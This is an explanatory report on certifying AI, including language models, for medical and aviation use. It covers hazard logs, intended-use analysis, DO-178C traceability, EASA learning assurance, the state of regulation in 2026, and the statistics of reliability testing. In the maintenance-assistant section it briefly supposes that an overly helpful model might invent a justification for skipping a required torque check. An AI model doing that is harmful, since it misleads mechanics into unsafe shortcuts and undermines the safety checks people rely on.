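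Evidence from real use suggests that simulations can overstate risk. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, an AI therapist, and found a false-negative rate of 0.38 percent for suicide and self-harm risk, far below the failure rates on test sets. But the audit used another language model to judge whether a conversation should have been flagged. If both the original detector and the judge missed a veiled remark, the audit would not have counted it as a false negative. The judge's instructions included a warning that people at risk are often guarded.

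P2 is harder to defend than P1. A detector's miss rate doesn't measure what a desperate person does after a poor reply, so estimating P2 requires evidence about people. The researchers present their simulation as a way to make assumptions explicit and find where real-world evidence is needed. It is useful for that, but its figures are too uncertain to serve as measured probabilities in a risk file.

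### What an NHS hazard log records

In England, makers and health organisations record hazards in a hazard log. Under DCB0129 and DCB0160, the log lists each identified hazard with its controls and the supporting evidence. An invented entry for the letter tool might read:

- Hazard: the summary gives a wrong dose, and the doctor prescribes it.
- Control: the screen shows the matching line of the original letter beside every dose.
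- Evidence: in a trial with 60 planted errors, doctors caught 57.

Gigiu proposes that the documents the standards already require should also include evidence about how a model reaches its output. The proposal has five checkpoints, from hazard identification to monitoring after release. At the first, the maker looks for signs that the model relies on the wrong information and records any in the hazard log.

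Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs and laboratory results. SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, shows that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The model might therefore miss patients with unusual symptoms. The safety team logs this as a new hazard, and the developers retrain the model with additional data.

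The team in this example finds a hazard before any patient is harmed, which it could not do with an ordinary log of past errors. But the sepsis model has a short list of inputs, and a doctor knows roughly how much each should count. This approach is harder to apply to a language model because its inputs are words, and how much a word like "not" should count depends on the rest of the sentence.

For language models, Gigiu suggests other evidence, including records of the training data, links from each statement to its source, and summaries of the model's reasoning. Source links would help a doctor check a dose. Records of the training data might explain a known weakness but are much less likely to reveal that the model will misread a particular abbreviation. Gigiu uses explanations to corroborate other tests, and acknowledges that these explanations may not accurately describe what the model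 did.

### A list with no natural end

An aircraft's engineers can list its functions because they designed each one. A pump maker can go through the pump's parts, compare its list of hazards with reports about similar pumps, and reasonably argue that nothing important is missing. A general-purpose language model responds to whatever people type, so it has no closed list of functions. A model that summarises a discharge letter can also translate it, suggest another diagnosis, calculate a child's dose or advise a frightened patient. Each use brings its own hazards, and the maker has no obvious point at which to stop adding to the list.

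Open-ended output undermines the risk calculations used in aviation and medicine. Aviation divides its accident target among an assumed 100 failure conditions, but there is no comparable number for a general-purpose model. A medical device maker can estimate P1 and P2 for every hazard in its file, but those estimates don't cover hazards missing from the file.

A list of failure modes is easier to complete than a list of functions. Text on any subject can leave something out or state something false, so 14 categories might cover most errors. But errors in the same category can differ in severity. An omission may concern a patient's hobby or a penicillin allergy, so assessors can't give omissions a single severity score until they know what the text is for.

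Aviation has met a milder form of this problem. The FAA exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from its probability requirements because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine its probability. The agency has not been able to define suitable scenarios for this equipment, so it requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. This is a useful precedent for approving something without a complete list of scenarios, but the FAA's problem is easier because it knows what an escape slide is for and can specify how it should perform.

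Another approach is to assess each answer after the model has generated it. In *CareGuardAI* (2026), a system for chatbots that talk to patients, two small language models check every answer. One scores clinical safety on a five-level scale adapted from ISO 14971, and the other scores the risk of hallucination. The developers don't have to foresee every question, but they still have to show that the checkers can detect a dangerous answer on a subject nobody anticipated, which is much the same problem.

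### Reasoning backward to the intended use

*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) argues that makers of medical language models should change the order in which they manage risk. Under European device law, the maker first defines the intended use, then estimates, reduces and monitors the risks. The paper calls this "forward-walking" and says it fails when users can change what the product does.

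Their example is an imaginary tool that helps general practitioners decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 for suspected lung cancer. One doctor uploads an X-ray and asks for a report on possible cancer. Another asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess. To answer, the model has to distinguish between several lung diseases, which is outside the tool's intended use. The maker's original hazard list doesn't include a missed abscess.

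Hallucinations cause a second problem. The tool might invent symptoms of pneumonia and then diagnose empyema, a collection of pus around the lung. If the maker can't estimate how likely this is, it has to rank the hazard by severity alone. Assuming the worst case for every hallucination could make the whole tool look unacceptable, but ranking hallucinations low could hide a fatal error. Onitiu and colleagues add that further training may teach the model new tasks without removing its tendency to hallucinate.

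*LLMs in medicine require new forms of risk management* (Onitiu, 2025) proposes that the maker of a medical LLM start with a rough idea of its use, explore what the model can do, and then settle on a definition of that use it can defend. The maker would identify which questions the model can safely answer and how users should phrase them. It would record which risks each safeguard reduces and which remain, and decide which remaining risks are tolerable for which tasks. It would also plan to monitor risks that no safeguard removes, such as hallucination. The paper says that makers could do this within existing law.

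In a forward analysis of the letter-summarising tool, the team starts with the function "summarise discharge letters" and considers how a summary could be wrong, incomplete or late. In a backward analysis, the team starts with the model's capabilities, which include answering questions and giving medical advice. The team might then notice that discharge letters often contain questions, such as "Please advise whether to continue warfarin" (a drug that prevents blood clots). The model could answer the question instead of reporting it, and the doctor might mistake the answer for the hospital's advice. A forward analysis could easily miss this hazard because answering questions is not one of the tool's functions.

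The team can now narrow the tool's intended use to reporting what adult discharge letters contain, without adding advice, for doctors who have the original letter open. The team can also remove the box where users type their own requests, and test the model on letters that contain questions. It can then return to the ordinary forward analysis with a much shorter list of functions.

However, the backward analysis does not provide a rule for when to stop looking for hazards. The team found the warfarin hazard because somebody thought of questions in letters, and the model may have other abilities that nobody thought to explore. Writing down an intended use also does not restrain the model, which can still give advice unless something prevents it. The list became shorter mainly because the team removed features from the product. The selling point of a general medical assistant is that doctors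 can ask it anything, so its maker would have to give up much of that appeal to get the same benefit.

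## Specifying behaviour and tracing it to the product

For ordinary aircraft software, engineers break the intended use down into requirements, write code for each one, and show that every piece of code serves a requirement. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets out how to do this. A reviewer can then find out who asked for any behaviour of the program and why.

### One requirement through DO-178C

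In a hypothetical example, an aircraft's designers want a warning horn to sound if the pilots are about to land with the wheels up. This is the system requirement, and it describes the aircraft without mentioning software.

The software engineers turn it into a high-level requirement that the program sound the horn within half a second when the aircraft is below 500 feet, the flaps are in the landing position and the wheels are not down. They then write low-level requirements, which must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. One might read, "Check the height every 0.1 seconds. After three readings in a row below 500 feet, set LOW to true."

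An engineer added the requirement for three readings so that one faulty reading could not set off the horn. Because it does not come from a higher-level requirement, it is a "derived requirement" under DO-178C. The engineers must pass it to the people doing the safety assessment, who can judge whether a delay of up to 0.3 seconds matters.

The programmer then writes the decision: if LOW and FLAPS and WHEELS_UP, sound the horn. The team records the links between levels in both directions, so a reviewer can follow them down to check that every requirement became code, or up to check that all the code has a requirement.

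Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests ran, which engineers call structural coverage. Suppose the programmer left in a line that silences the horn when a maintenance switch is on. No requirement mentions the switch, so no test turns it on, and the coverage report shows that the line never ran. The team must then delete the line or add the missing requirement and test.

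How thorough the coverage must be depends on the assurance level:

| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Each condition changes the outcome by itself |
| B | 69 | 18 | Each decision comes out both true and false |
| C | 62 | 5 | Each statement runs at least once |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |

Engineers call the level A criterion modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. For the horn it takes four tests:

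| Test | Low | Flaps in landing position | Wheels up | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sounds |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Silent |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Silent |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Silent |

Test 1 alone satisfies level C, and tests 1 and 2 together satisfy level B. If the programmer had written "LOW and (FLAPS or WHEELS_UP)" by mistake, the program would pass tests 1 and 2 but fail tests 3 and 4, because the horn would sound when it should be silent. A decision with 20 conditions has about a million combinations, but 21 tests are usually enough to satisfy MC/DC.

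Level A has only one other objective that level B lacks. If the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, adds instructions that match nothing in the source, the maker must verify those too. The remaining difference is that level A requires someone other than the author to check much more of the work.

### The same chain in a language model

If engineers tried to develop the hospital's letter-summarising tool this way, they could write the system requirement that the doctor gets a correct list of the patient's medicines. They could also write a high-level requirement that the summary gives the name, dose and frequency of each medicine as written in the letter. Testers could check any summary against this high-level requirement.

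Tracing fails at the next step, because a language model's developers don't write rules for recognising a dose. They run a training process that adjusts billions of weights, the numbers the model uses in its calculations, until it predicts text better. No low-level requirement corresponds to any one weight. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two standards bodies' joint committee on their draft standard for machine learning, describes the low-level design that training produces as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

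The engineers could link the requirement "summarise letters correctly" to all the weights, but the link would be useless because every other requirement would link to the same billions of numbers. Changing some of those numbers to correct one dose might also spoil summaries of other letters. In the horn program, by contrast, a reviewer who doubts the height check can go to the few lines that perform it.

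The program that runs the model is easier to specify. It multiplies matrices, turns scores into probabilities and picks tokens, and engineers can write low-level requirements for all of this. They could trace each line of code to a requirement and meet the coverage criterion for level A. This would be worth doing, because a bug in the program could corrupt every summary. But the program runs the same lines whether the model writes 5 mg or 50 mg, so full coverage of the code doesn't show which dose the model has learned to write. Measuring coverage of neurons instead of lines doesn't help, because one test can exercise every neuron, as Bezzecchi and colleagues pointed out.

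Coverage also no longer reveals functions that nobody requested. The coverage report exposed the line that silenced the horn because that line never ran. No coverage report can expose the letter tool's ability to give medical advice, because that ability has no separate lines of code.

| Link | Warning horn | Letter tool |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Cover everything the program does | Cover doses and other facts a tester can check |
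| Low-level requirements | Cover all the code | Cover the program that runs the model, but not the weights |
| Tests | Four settle how the conditions combine | Each settles one letter |
| Structural coverage | Exposes untested and unrequested code | Exposes neither in what the model has learned |

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described similar gaps in *New ATM Requirement* (2024), a presentation on certifying AI for air traffic management. It listed missing links between requirements and data, and between the parts of an algorithm and its outputs. It also noted that tests may be repeatable only with models that no longer change.

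These gaps affect small neural networks as well as language models. Regulators who want to approve any trained model therefore need some other reason to believe that it meets its requirements.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to get that confidence from the training data, the training process and the tests, an approach it calls learning assurance. In the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, developers take planned, systematic steps to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They must also show that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalises to inputs outside its training data, and is robust to small disturbances.

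Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. Requirements go down the left side in increasing detail, the code is at the bottom, and tests go up the right side, each matched to a level of requirements. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. In outline, the developers:

1. Write requirements for the machine learning constituent, meaning the model together with the data processing it needs.
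2. Specify the data, collect and label it, and divide it into sets for training, for tuning and for the final test.
3. Train the model and choose the best version.
4. Test that version on data it has not seen, and estimate how much worse it might perform on new inputs.
5. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware, and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. Test the constituent on that hardware, first by itself and then as part of the larger system.

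The first four steps make up the learning V, and the last two bring the model back into the ordinary process. Other engineers can treat the constituent as one part with its own requirements, much as they would a pump or a radio. The existing standards still apply to the rest of the aircraft and to the code that runs the model.

The fifth step is needed because developers train the model on powerful computers and then move it to a much smaller one, which may round numbers differently. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the maker must analyse the effect of any later change to the hardware or software that runs the model, because the earlier approval does not automatically carry over.

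Developers must also document how they produced each version, from the raw data to the finished model. If the model behaves oddly, investigators can use these records to look for a cause, such as mislabelled images. The records partly do for data what traceability does for code. But a model can still give wrong answers even if its training process was faultless, whereas a program without coding errors does what its low-level requirements describe.

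EASA seems to accept this limit. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog post on the opening chapters of the agency's latest draft guidance, says the aim is to manage uncertainty within bounds, because learning systems have too many possible inputs for anyone to verify every behaviour.

The maker sets those bounds by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the AI component is meant to work. EASA uses a broader term, the operational domain, for the conditions in which the whole system is meant to work. According to mefby, the agency calls the pair a "proxy" for traceability. If nobody can trace an output to a rule, the maker can at least show that the output occurred under conditions for which the developers collected data and tested the model.

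An operational design domain (ODD) can stand in for a trace, but it provides weaker evidence. A trace can be used to explain why the horn sounded on a particular approach, whereas an ODD shows only that a model usually performed well under similar conditions. Its value therefore depends on how clearly "similar" is defined.

### A runway detector

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on AI, published in 2024, includes a use case on visual landing guidance. A hypothetical system of this kind shows how an ODD works. A forward-facing camera on a small aircraft films the approach, and a neural network marks the edges of the runway on a display.

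The designers want each edge to appear within 10 metres of its true position from 5 km away. The camera has 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, so each pixel covers 0.015 degrees, or about 1.3 metres at that distance. The engineers can therefore require the network to place each edge within 7 pixels of its true position. This turns a requirement for the aircraft into one for the network, much as they did with the horn. They stop at 5 km because a runway 30 metres wide is only about 23 pixels across at that distance.

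They then declare the ODD:

| Condition | Declared range | How the aircraft can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 300 m to 5 km | Satellite navigation |
| Angle of descent | 2 to 4 degrees | Navigation and altimeter |
| Height of the sun | At least 5 degrees above the horizon | Clock and position |
| Visibility | At least 8 km | Airport weather report |
| Runway | Asphalt or concrete, without snow | Database and airport reports |
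| Camera | The approved model, with a clean lens | Only in part |

The ranges determine what data the engineers need. With four bands of distance, three of sun height, two of visibility and two surfaces, there are 48 combinations. If the engineers want 500 images of each, they need 24,000. They can also spot a combination with no images before training begins. They should take the test images from airports that don't appear in the training set. Otherwise, a network that had memorised a runway could pass, because successive frames from one approach look almost the same.

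Suppose the network often misses concrete runways in low sun. Nobody can find the weight responsible, but the engineers can look up that combination in the training data and find that nearly all the images came from two airports. They can then collect more images and retrain the network. In the finished aircraft, a simple monitor can switch off the display when the sun is too low or the aircraft is too far away.

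The ODD can still omit a condition that matters. A large white X on a runway means the runway is closed. If nobody thought of closed runways, the network may mark one as if it were open, even in perfect weather and well inside every declared range. The engineers can add the condition once they know about it, but they have no proof that the list is then complete.

Even so, the ODD is very useful here because most of its conditions are quantities that instruments can measure. Every image also has one correct answer that a person can mark, and engineers who test at 2 km and 3 km have some reason to expect similar results at 2.5 km.

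### A maintenance assistant that accepts free text

Suppose an airline wants an assistant for its mechanics. A mechanic types a question, and a language model answers it using the maintenance manual.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants where the boundaries of a system's intended domain lie and what nobody should use it for. The airline can answer in part:

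- Users: the airline's licensed mechanics
- Aircraft: one type, with the current edition of the manual
- Language: English, up to 1,000 characters per message
- Subject: wheels and brakes

Consider three messages that all fit this description:

- "What's the torque for the main wheel nut?"
- "Is it the same on the other side?"
- "Can I skip the second torque check if we leave in ten minutes?"

The manual gives one answer to the first question. The meaning of the second depends on the earlier conversation. The third is a request for permission that the manual doesn't give, and an overly helpful model might invent a justification.

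The airline could exclude requests to skip a step, but it would then have to recognise them. "Is the second check still needed after a brake change?" might be a sincere question about the procedure or a polite request to skip the check. The runway system needs only a clock and a position to check the height of the sun. A monitor for the assistant would have to interpret the message, so it would probably be another language model, with errors of its own.

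The airline also has no scale on which to arrange the messages, so its engineers cannot find an untested question that lies between two tested ones the way 2.5 km lies between 2 and 3 km. Sorting the messages by topic, such as torque, lubrication or inspection, and requiring 500 tests of each would not solve this. The first and third messages are both about torque, yet good answers to hundreds of questions like the first are weak evidence of a good answer to the third.

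Some requirements on the answers are easy to write. For example, any torque value must match the manual, and a conventional program can check this if it can tell which part the answer refers to. A requirement to include every relevant warning is much harder to specify, because relevance depends on what the mechanic is about to do. An expert can usually judge an answer after reading it, but the airline cannot list every question in advance or define a correct answer to each. Makers of generative medical devices have a similar gap in their design inputs, the written requirements from which they develop a device.

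Learning assurance is also hard to apply at its second step. If the airline licenses a general-purpose model, it probably can't inspect the training data, and the developer didn't collect that data to represent aircraft maintenance. The airline can gather its own questions for testing and further training. This gives a regulator evidence about the end of the process but leaves most of the learning unexamined.

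A menu would solve most of these problems. If mechanics chose from 300 parts and 10 tasks, there would be 3,000 possible requests, and engineers could check the answer to each one. However, a conventional program could look up the same answers, so the airline would no longer need a generative model. The airline might do better to keep free-text requests and have mechanics check every answer in the manual, since EASA thinks a tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

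### The rules in December 2026

As of December 2026, neither Europe nor the United States has a settled procedure for certifying a language model for use in an aircraft. The main European proposal leaves generative AI for later, the draft international standard covers only supervised learning, and the FAA works case by case.

EASA's guidance classifies AI by how much authority people hand over to it. Level 1 assists a person who makes the decisions, Level 2 can act while a person oversees it, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to D. The maintenance assistant would presumably count as Level 1, so its lack of autonomy would work in its favour, but the technique it uses is an obstacle.

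Issue 02 of the concept paper covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. It places large language models under "hybrid AI", a category it leaves to later issues. The guidance isn't binding, but EASA can use it to set conditions for individual projects while formal rules are in preparation.

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It responds to the EU's AI Act, which requires the agency to bring the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation rules. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised learning, in which the training examples carry the correct answers, and unsupervised learning, in which they don't. It applies to Levels 1 and 2. EASA lists generative AI among the techniques it will add later, so the proposal doesn't yet cover language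 models, even though developers first train them on text without labelled answers.

The comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to the comments or issue a second proposal. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) had reported that the agency would issue the second proposal in 2026. That proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation but, as described, would not by itself extend it to generative AI.

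Issue 03 of the concept paper may go further. EASA published it as a draft on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that the draft adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3 systems. The announcement doesn't mention language models, but according to mefby, the draft covers them and would allow off-the-shelf models (those already trained by someone else) with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance.

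This is a second-hand account of draft guidance, so a maker should check the original wording before relying on it. If it is accurate, EASA would accept evidence about how a finished model performs where a maker can't supply full evidence about how it learned. That would suit a maintenance assistant better than the W-shaped process does, but the maker would still have to define which questions the evaluation must cover.

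SAE International and EUROCAE, the standards bodies behind the presentation on traceability, are jointly writing a more detailed standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including an analysis of what reinforcement learning would need, are due in June 2027.

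The first issue will cover only supervised learning in models that don't change in service, and only up to assurance level C. A maker could not use it for the level A emergency lighting that Luettig and colleagues studied, let alone for a language model. EASA has also said it will initially accept no machine learning at level A or B. According to mefby, draft Issue 03 would let a system move down one assurance level if it demonstrably made operations safer overall, except for the most catastrophic failures. A runway detector at level B might then drop to level C, which the standard covers.

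The committee draws on both of the older approaches to failure. It regards a deployed model as software, which is either correct and approved or incorrect and not approved, and it treats the supporting hardware as subject to random failure. But it also describes safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds, so a model can count as "correct" if it gives wrong answers rarely enough. This is workable for a runway detector whose test images represent the landing approaches it will meet, but a threshold means much less when nobody can define the questions it applies to.

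| Document | Status | Position on language models |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | Left to later issues |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, awaiting responses to comments in September 2026 | Left to a later extension |
| EASA's second proposal | Still to come in September 2026 | None announced |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft, comments closed in August 2026 | Reportedly admitted within limits |
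| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Outside the first issue |

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. It starts with functions whose failure would do little harm. Makers and the agency agree on the necessary evidence in an issue paper, which establishes how one project will meet the existing rules. As of 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policies on any subject.

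Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how this worked for the Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its ODD, and its training data and process, along with test results. The FAA accepted this approach in an issue paper and did not relax the assurance level, even though the network was only part of a larger program.

The task was easier than the precedent might suggest because the function was level D. DO-178C has no structural coverage objective at level D and does not require makers to verify low-level requirements, so level D software doesn't need most of the links that a neural network breaks. A language model at level D would benefit in the same way. Its maker would still have to write high-level requirements and test every one, which is the difficult part for the maintenance assistant.

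The FAA and EASA disagree about what deserves most attention. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over the finished model. The FAA wants makers to set requirements for the model's precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence level and sensitivity to small input changes, and for the completeness of its data. Makers would then show that the deployed system meets these requirements.

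An airline that licenses a model might prefer the FAA's approach, because it can test a finished model even if it can't see how the developer trained it. But the airline would still need to know the expected output to measure precision, and it would have to cover the whole range of valid inputs to show that its data are complete. It can't do either for the assistant unless it restricts what mechanics may ask.

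## How much testing supports how strong a claim

A hospital that can't trace the letter tool's behaviour to written requirements can still run the tool on many letters and count the mistakes. How strong a claim it can then make depends on how many letters it tested, how it chose them, and who checked the summaries.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the tool makes a dangerous error in a fraction p of its summaries, and each summary is an independent test. The chance that one summary has no dangerous error is 1 − p, so the chance that n summaries in a row have none is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 100, the chance of 299 summaries in a row without a dangerous error is just under 5 percent. A hospital that finds no dangerous errors in 299 summaries can therefore claim, at the customary 95 percent confidence, that the dangerous-error rate is below 1 in 100.

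For any other rate, the hospital requires (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 5 percent and solves for n:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The top of the fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small p the bottom is close to −p, so n is roughly 3/p. Aviation sets its targets per flight hour, so there each test is an hour of operation without a failure:

| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests needed | Time if each test lasts an hour |
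|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | About 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | About 3 million | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | About 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | About 300 million | 34,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | About 3 billion | 340,000 years |

If a tool passes 2,995 tests without an error, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. This means that a tool with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass all those tests at most 5 percent of the time. People often misread it as a 95 percent chance that the tool's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, but that chance also depends on how good the tool was likely to be before testing.

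The bound applies only if testing finds no errors. With one error, the hospital needs about 4,700 tests to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, and with two it needs about 6,300. It should set its acceptance criterion (the threshold that the result must meet) before it starts, because a tester who can stop whenever the results look good may pass an inadequate tool by chance. If the developers change the prompt after an error, they have a new version of the tool, and the test count restarts at zero.

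Error-free test runs in the medical literature tend to be short. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, cites one in which a model answered 60 questions from caregivers without fabricating anything. By the formula, that result is compatible with a fabrication rate of up to 4.9 percent, or about one answer in 20.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

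The last row of the table gives aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a similar target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies of the system running day and night, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear, and a single failure gives only a crude estimate of the rate.

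The two NASA researchers also examined a shortcut called a reliability growth model. Programmers fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line to predict later rates. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued and the program handled ten inputs a second, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

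*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that successive fixes improve a program less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and later fixes remove rarer ones. It cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

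They also worked out what a clean run should lead someone to expect if that person has no other knowledge of the program. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of running for another million. A developer's good record also gives limited assurance. By a similar calculation, if ten products built with the same development method all met their target, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will not.

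These arguments have held up well. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* likewise says that the bounds from testing are not low enough for avionics.

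Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and let testers run each one quickly. Testers can then fit centuries of use into a short test. At ten tests a second, a system that gets one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing to meet their target, compared with 1.1 million years for one that gets ten inputs a second.

A few servers could run the letter tool on a year's letters in much less than a year, but Butler and Finelli point out that the tester must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Suppose two doctors each spend ten minutes checking a summary. They need 1,000 hours for 3,000 summaries, which a company could afford. For 300,000 summaries they need 100,000 hours, or about 60 years of one doctor's working time. If doctors must read everything, the strongest claim that testing can practically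 support is probably a failure rate of around 1 in 10,000.

### What prior evidence adds

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian methods let them state a belief before the test and update it with the results, but they normally have to give a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can justify that much detail, and when failures are rare, the details they invent can determine the answer.

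Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. In the version presented in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor needs only one substantial belief, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000", and a lower bound on the rate. The method then uses the least favourable of all the detailed sets of beliefs that fit these statements.

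Write θ for the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most ε, and p for the higher rate that the maker wants to rule out. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula places all the remaining doubt, 1 − θ, at the rate p itself. This is the worst case, because a bad tool is hardest to tell from a good one when it only just fails to meet the claim.

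For a claim that the letter tool's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence, the starting belief makes a large difference:

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Under the usual statistics, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it causes them no more often than a human driver. An assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human needs 69 million miles, and one who is only 10 percent sure needs 476 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes this use of prior confidence as a way to reduce testing to a feasible level when that confidence is already fairly high.

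Under this method, no amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stronger than ε, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in anything better. Failures also sharply increase the amount of testing needed. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the assessor began with 90 percent confidence and the car has had one fatal accident. The car then needs 3.9 billion miles to support the claim, compared with 243 million under the usual statistics.

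The 90 percent is hard to justify. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that can stop the vehicle and that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be safe. A language model used by itself offers neither kind of support. Its maker could point to the good record of an earlier model, but Littlewood and Strigini object that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and this seems at least as true of two language models.

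A conventional program that compares every dose with the original letter would be a better reason for confidence, because engineers can inspect it. If the hospital had good grounds for 90 percent confidence, it would need more than 2,000 fewer tests, saving about 700 hours of doctors' time. That saving is worthwhile, but the evidence would still fall far short of supporting a one-in-a-billion claim.

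### Choosing tests that resemble real use

The formulas assume that the tests follow the operational profile, meaning each kind of input is as common in the test as it will be in real use. Suppose a hospital uses a tool to summarize letters, 95 percent of which come from outpatient clinics and 5 percent from intensive care. If the tool makes errors in 0.2 percent of clinic summaries and 4 percent of intensive care summaries, its overall error rate is 0.39 percent. A tester who used only clinic letters would find 0.2 percent, and one who used equal numbers of each would find 2.1 percent, because their tests don't match the hospital's mix of letters.

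A representative test can still include too few cases from a small group to support a strong claim about it. Of 3,000 letters drawn at random from this hospital, about 150 would come from intensive care. If none of the 3,000 summaries had errors, the hospital could claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000 overall, but only below 1 in 50 for intensive care. It could test more intensive care letters, then weight the results by how common each group is to estimate the overall rate. It could do the same with difficult letters, provided it knows how often they arrive.

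The letter tool's maker has an advantage here because hospitals wrote letters long before the tool existed and can sample them from their archives. A new chatbot has no comparable archive, since people ask it things they would not ask a doctor or a search engine, and they change their questions as they learn what it can do. Benchmarks don't fill the gap. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which describes a system for scoring harm in medical answers, cites work showing that standard benchmarks contain too few questions of the kind patients ask.

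An error rate also applies only to the setting where it was measured. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody could calculate one site's rate from the other's. Researchers studying medical summaries have seldom tested whether error rates hold in new settings. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such research, cites a review of 30 studies in which only two tested a model on data from institutions or populations not involved in its development.

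### Repeated samples of one prompt

Makers can produce more test results cheaply by running each letter several times. These extra results are worth less than they seem, because a letter that confuses the model once will probably confuse it again. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same letter are no more alike than runs of different letters, and 1 if every run of a letter gives the same result. When testers run N letters m times each, the number of independent tests that would estimate the error rate equally well is

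N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 1,000 letters, 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 10,000 / 5.5, or about 1,800.

| Letters | Runs of each | Correlation | Equivalent independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 1,818 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 1,980 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | Any | 10,000 |

With a correlation of 0.5, rerunning the same letters can never provide more evidence than 2,000 independent tests would, so the tester learns much more by adding new letters.

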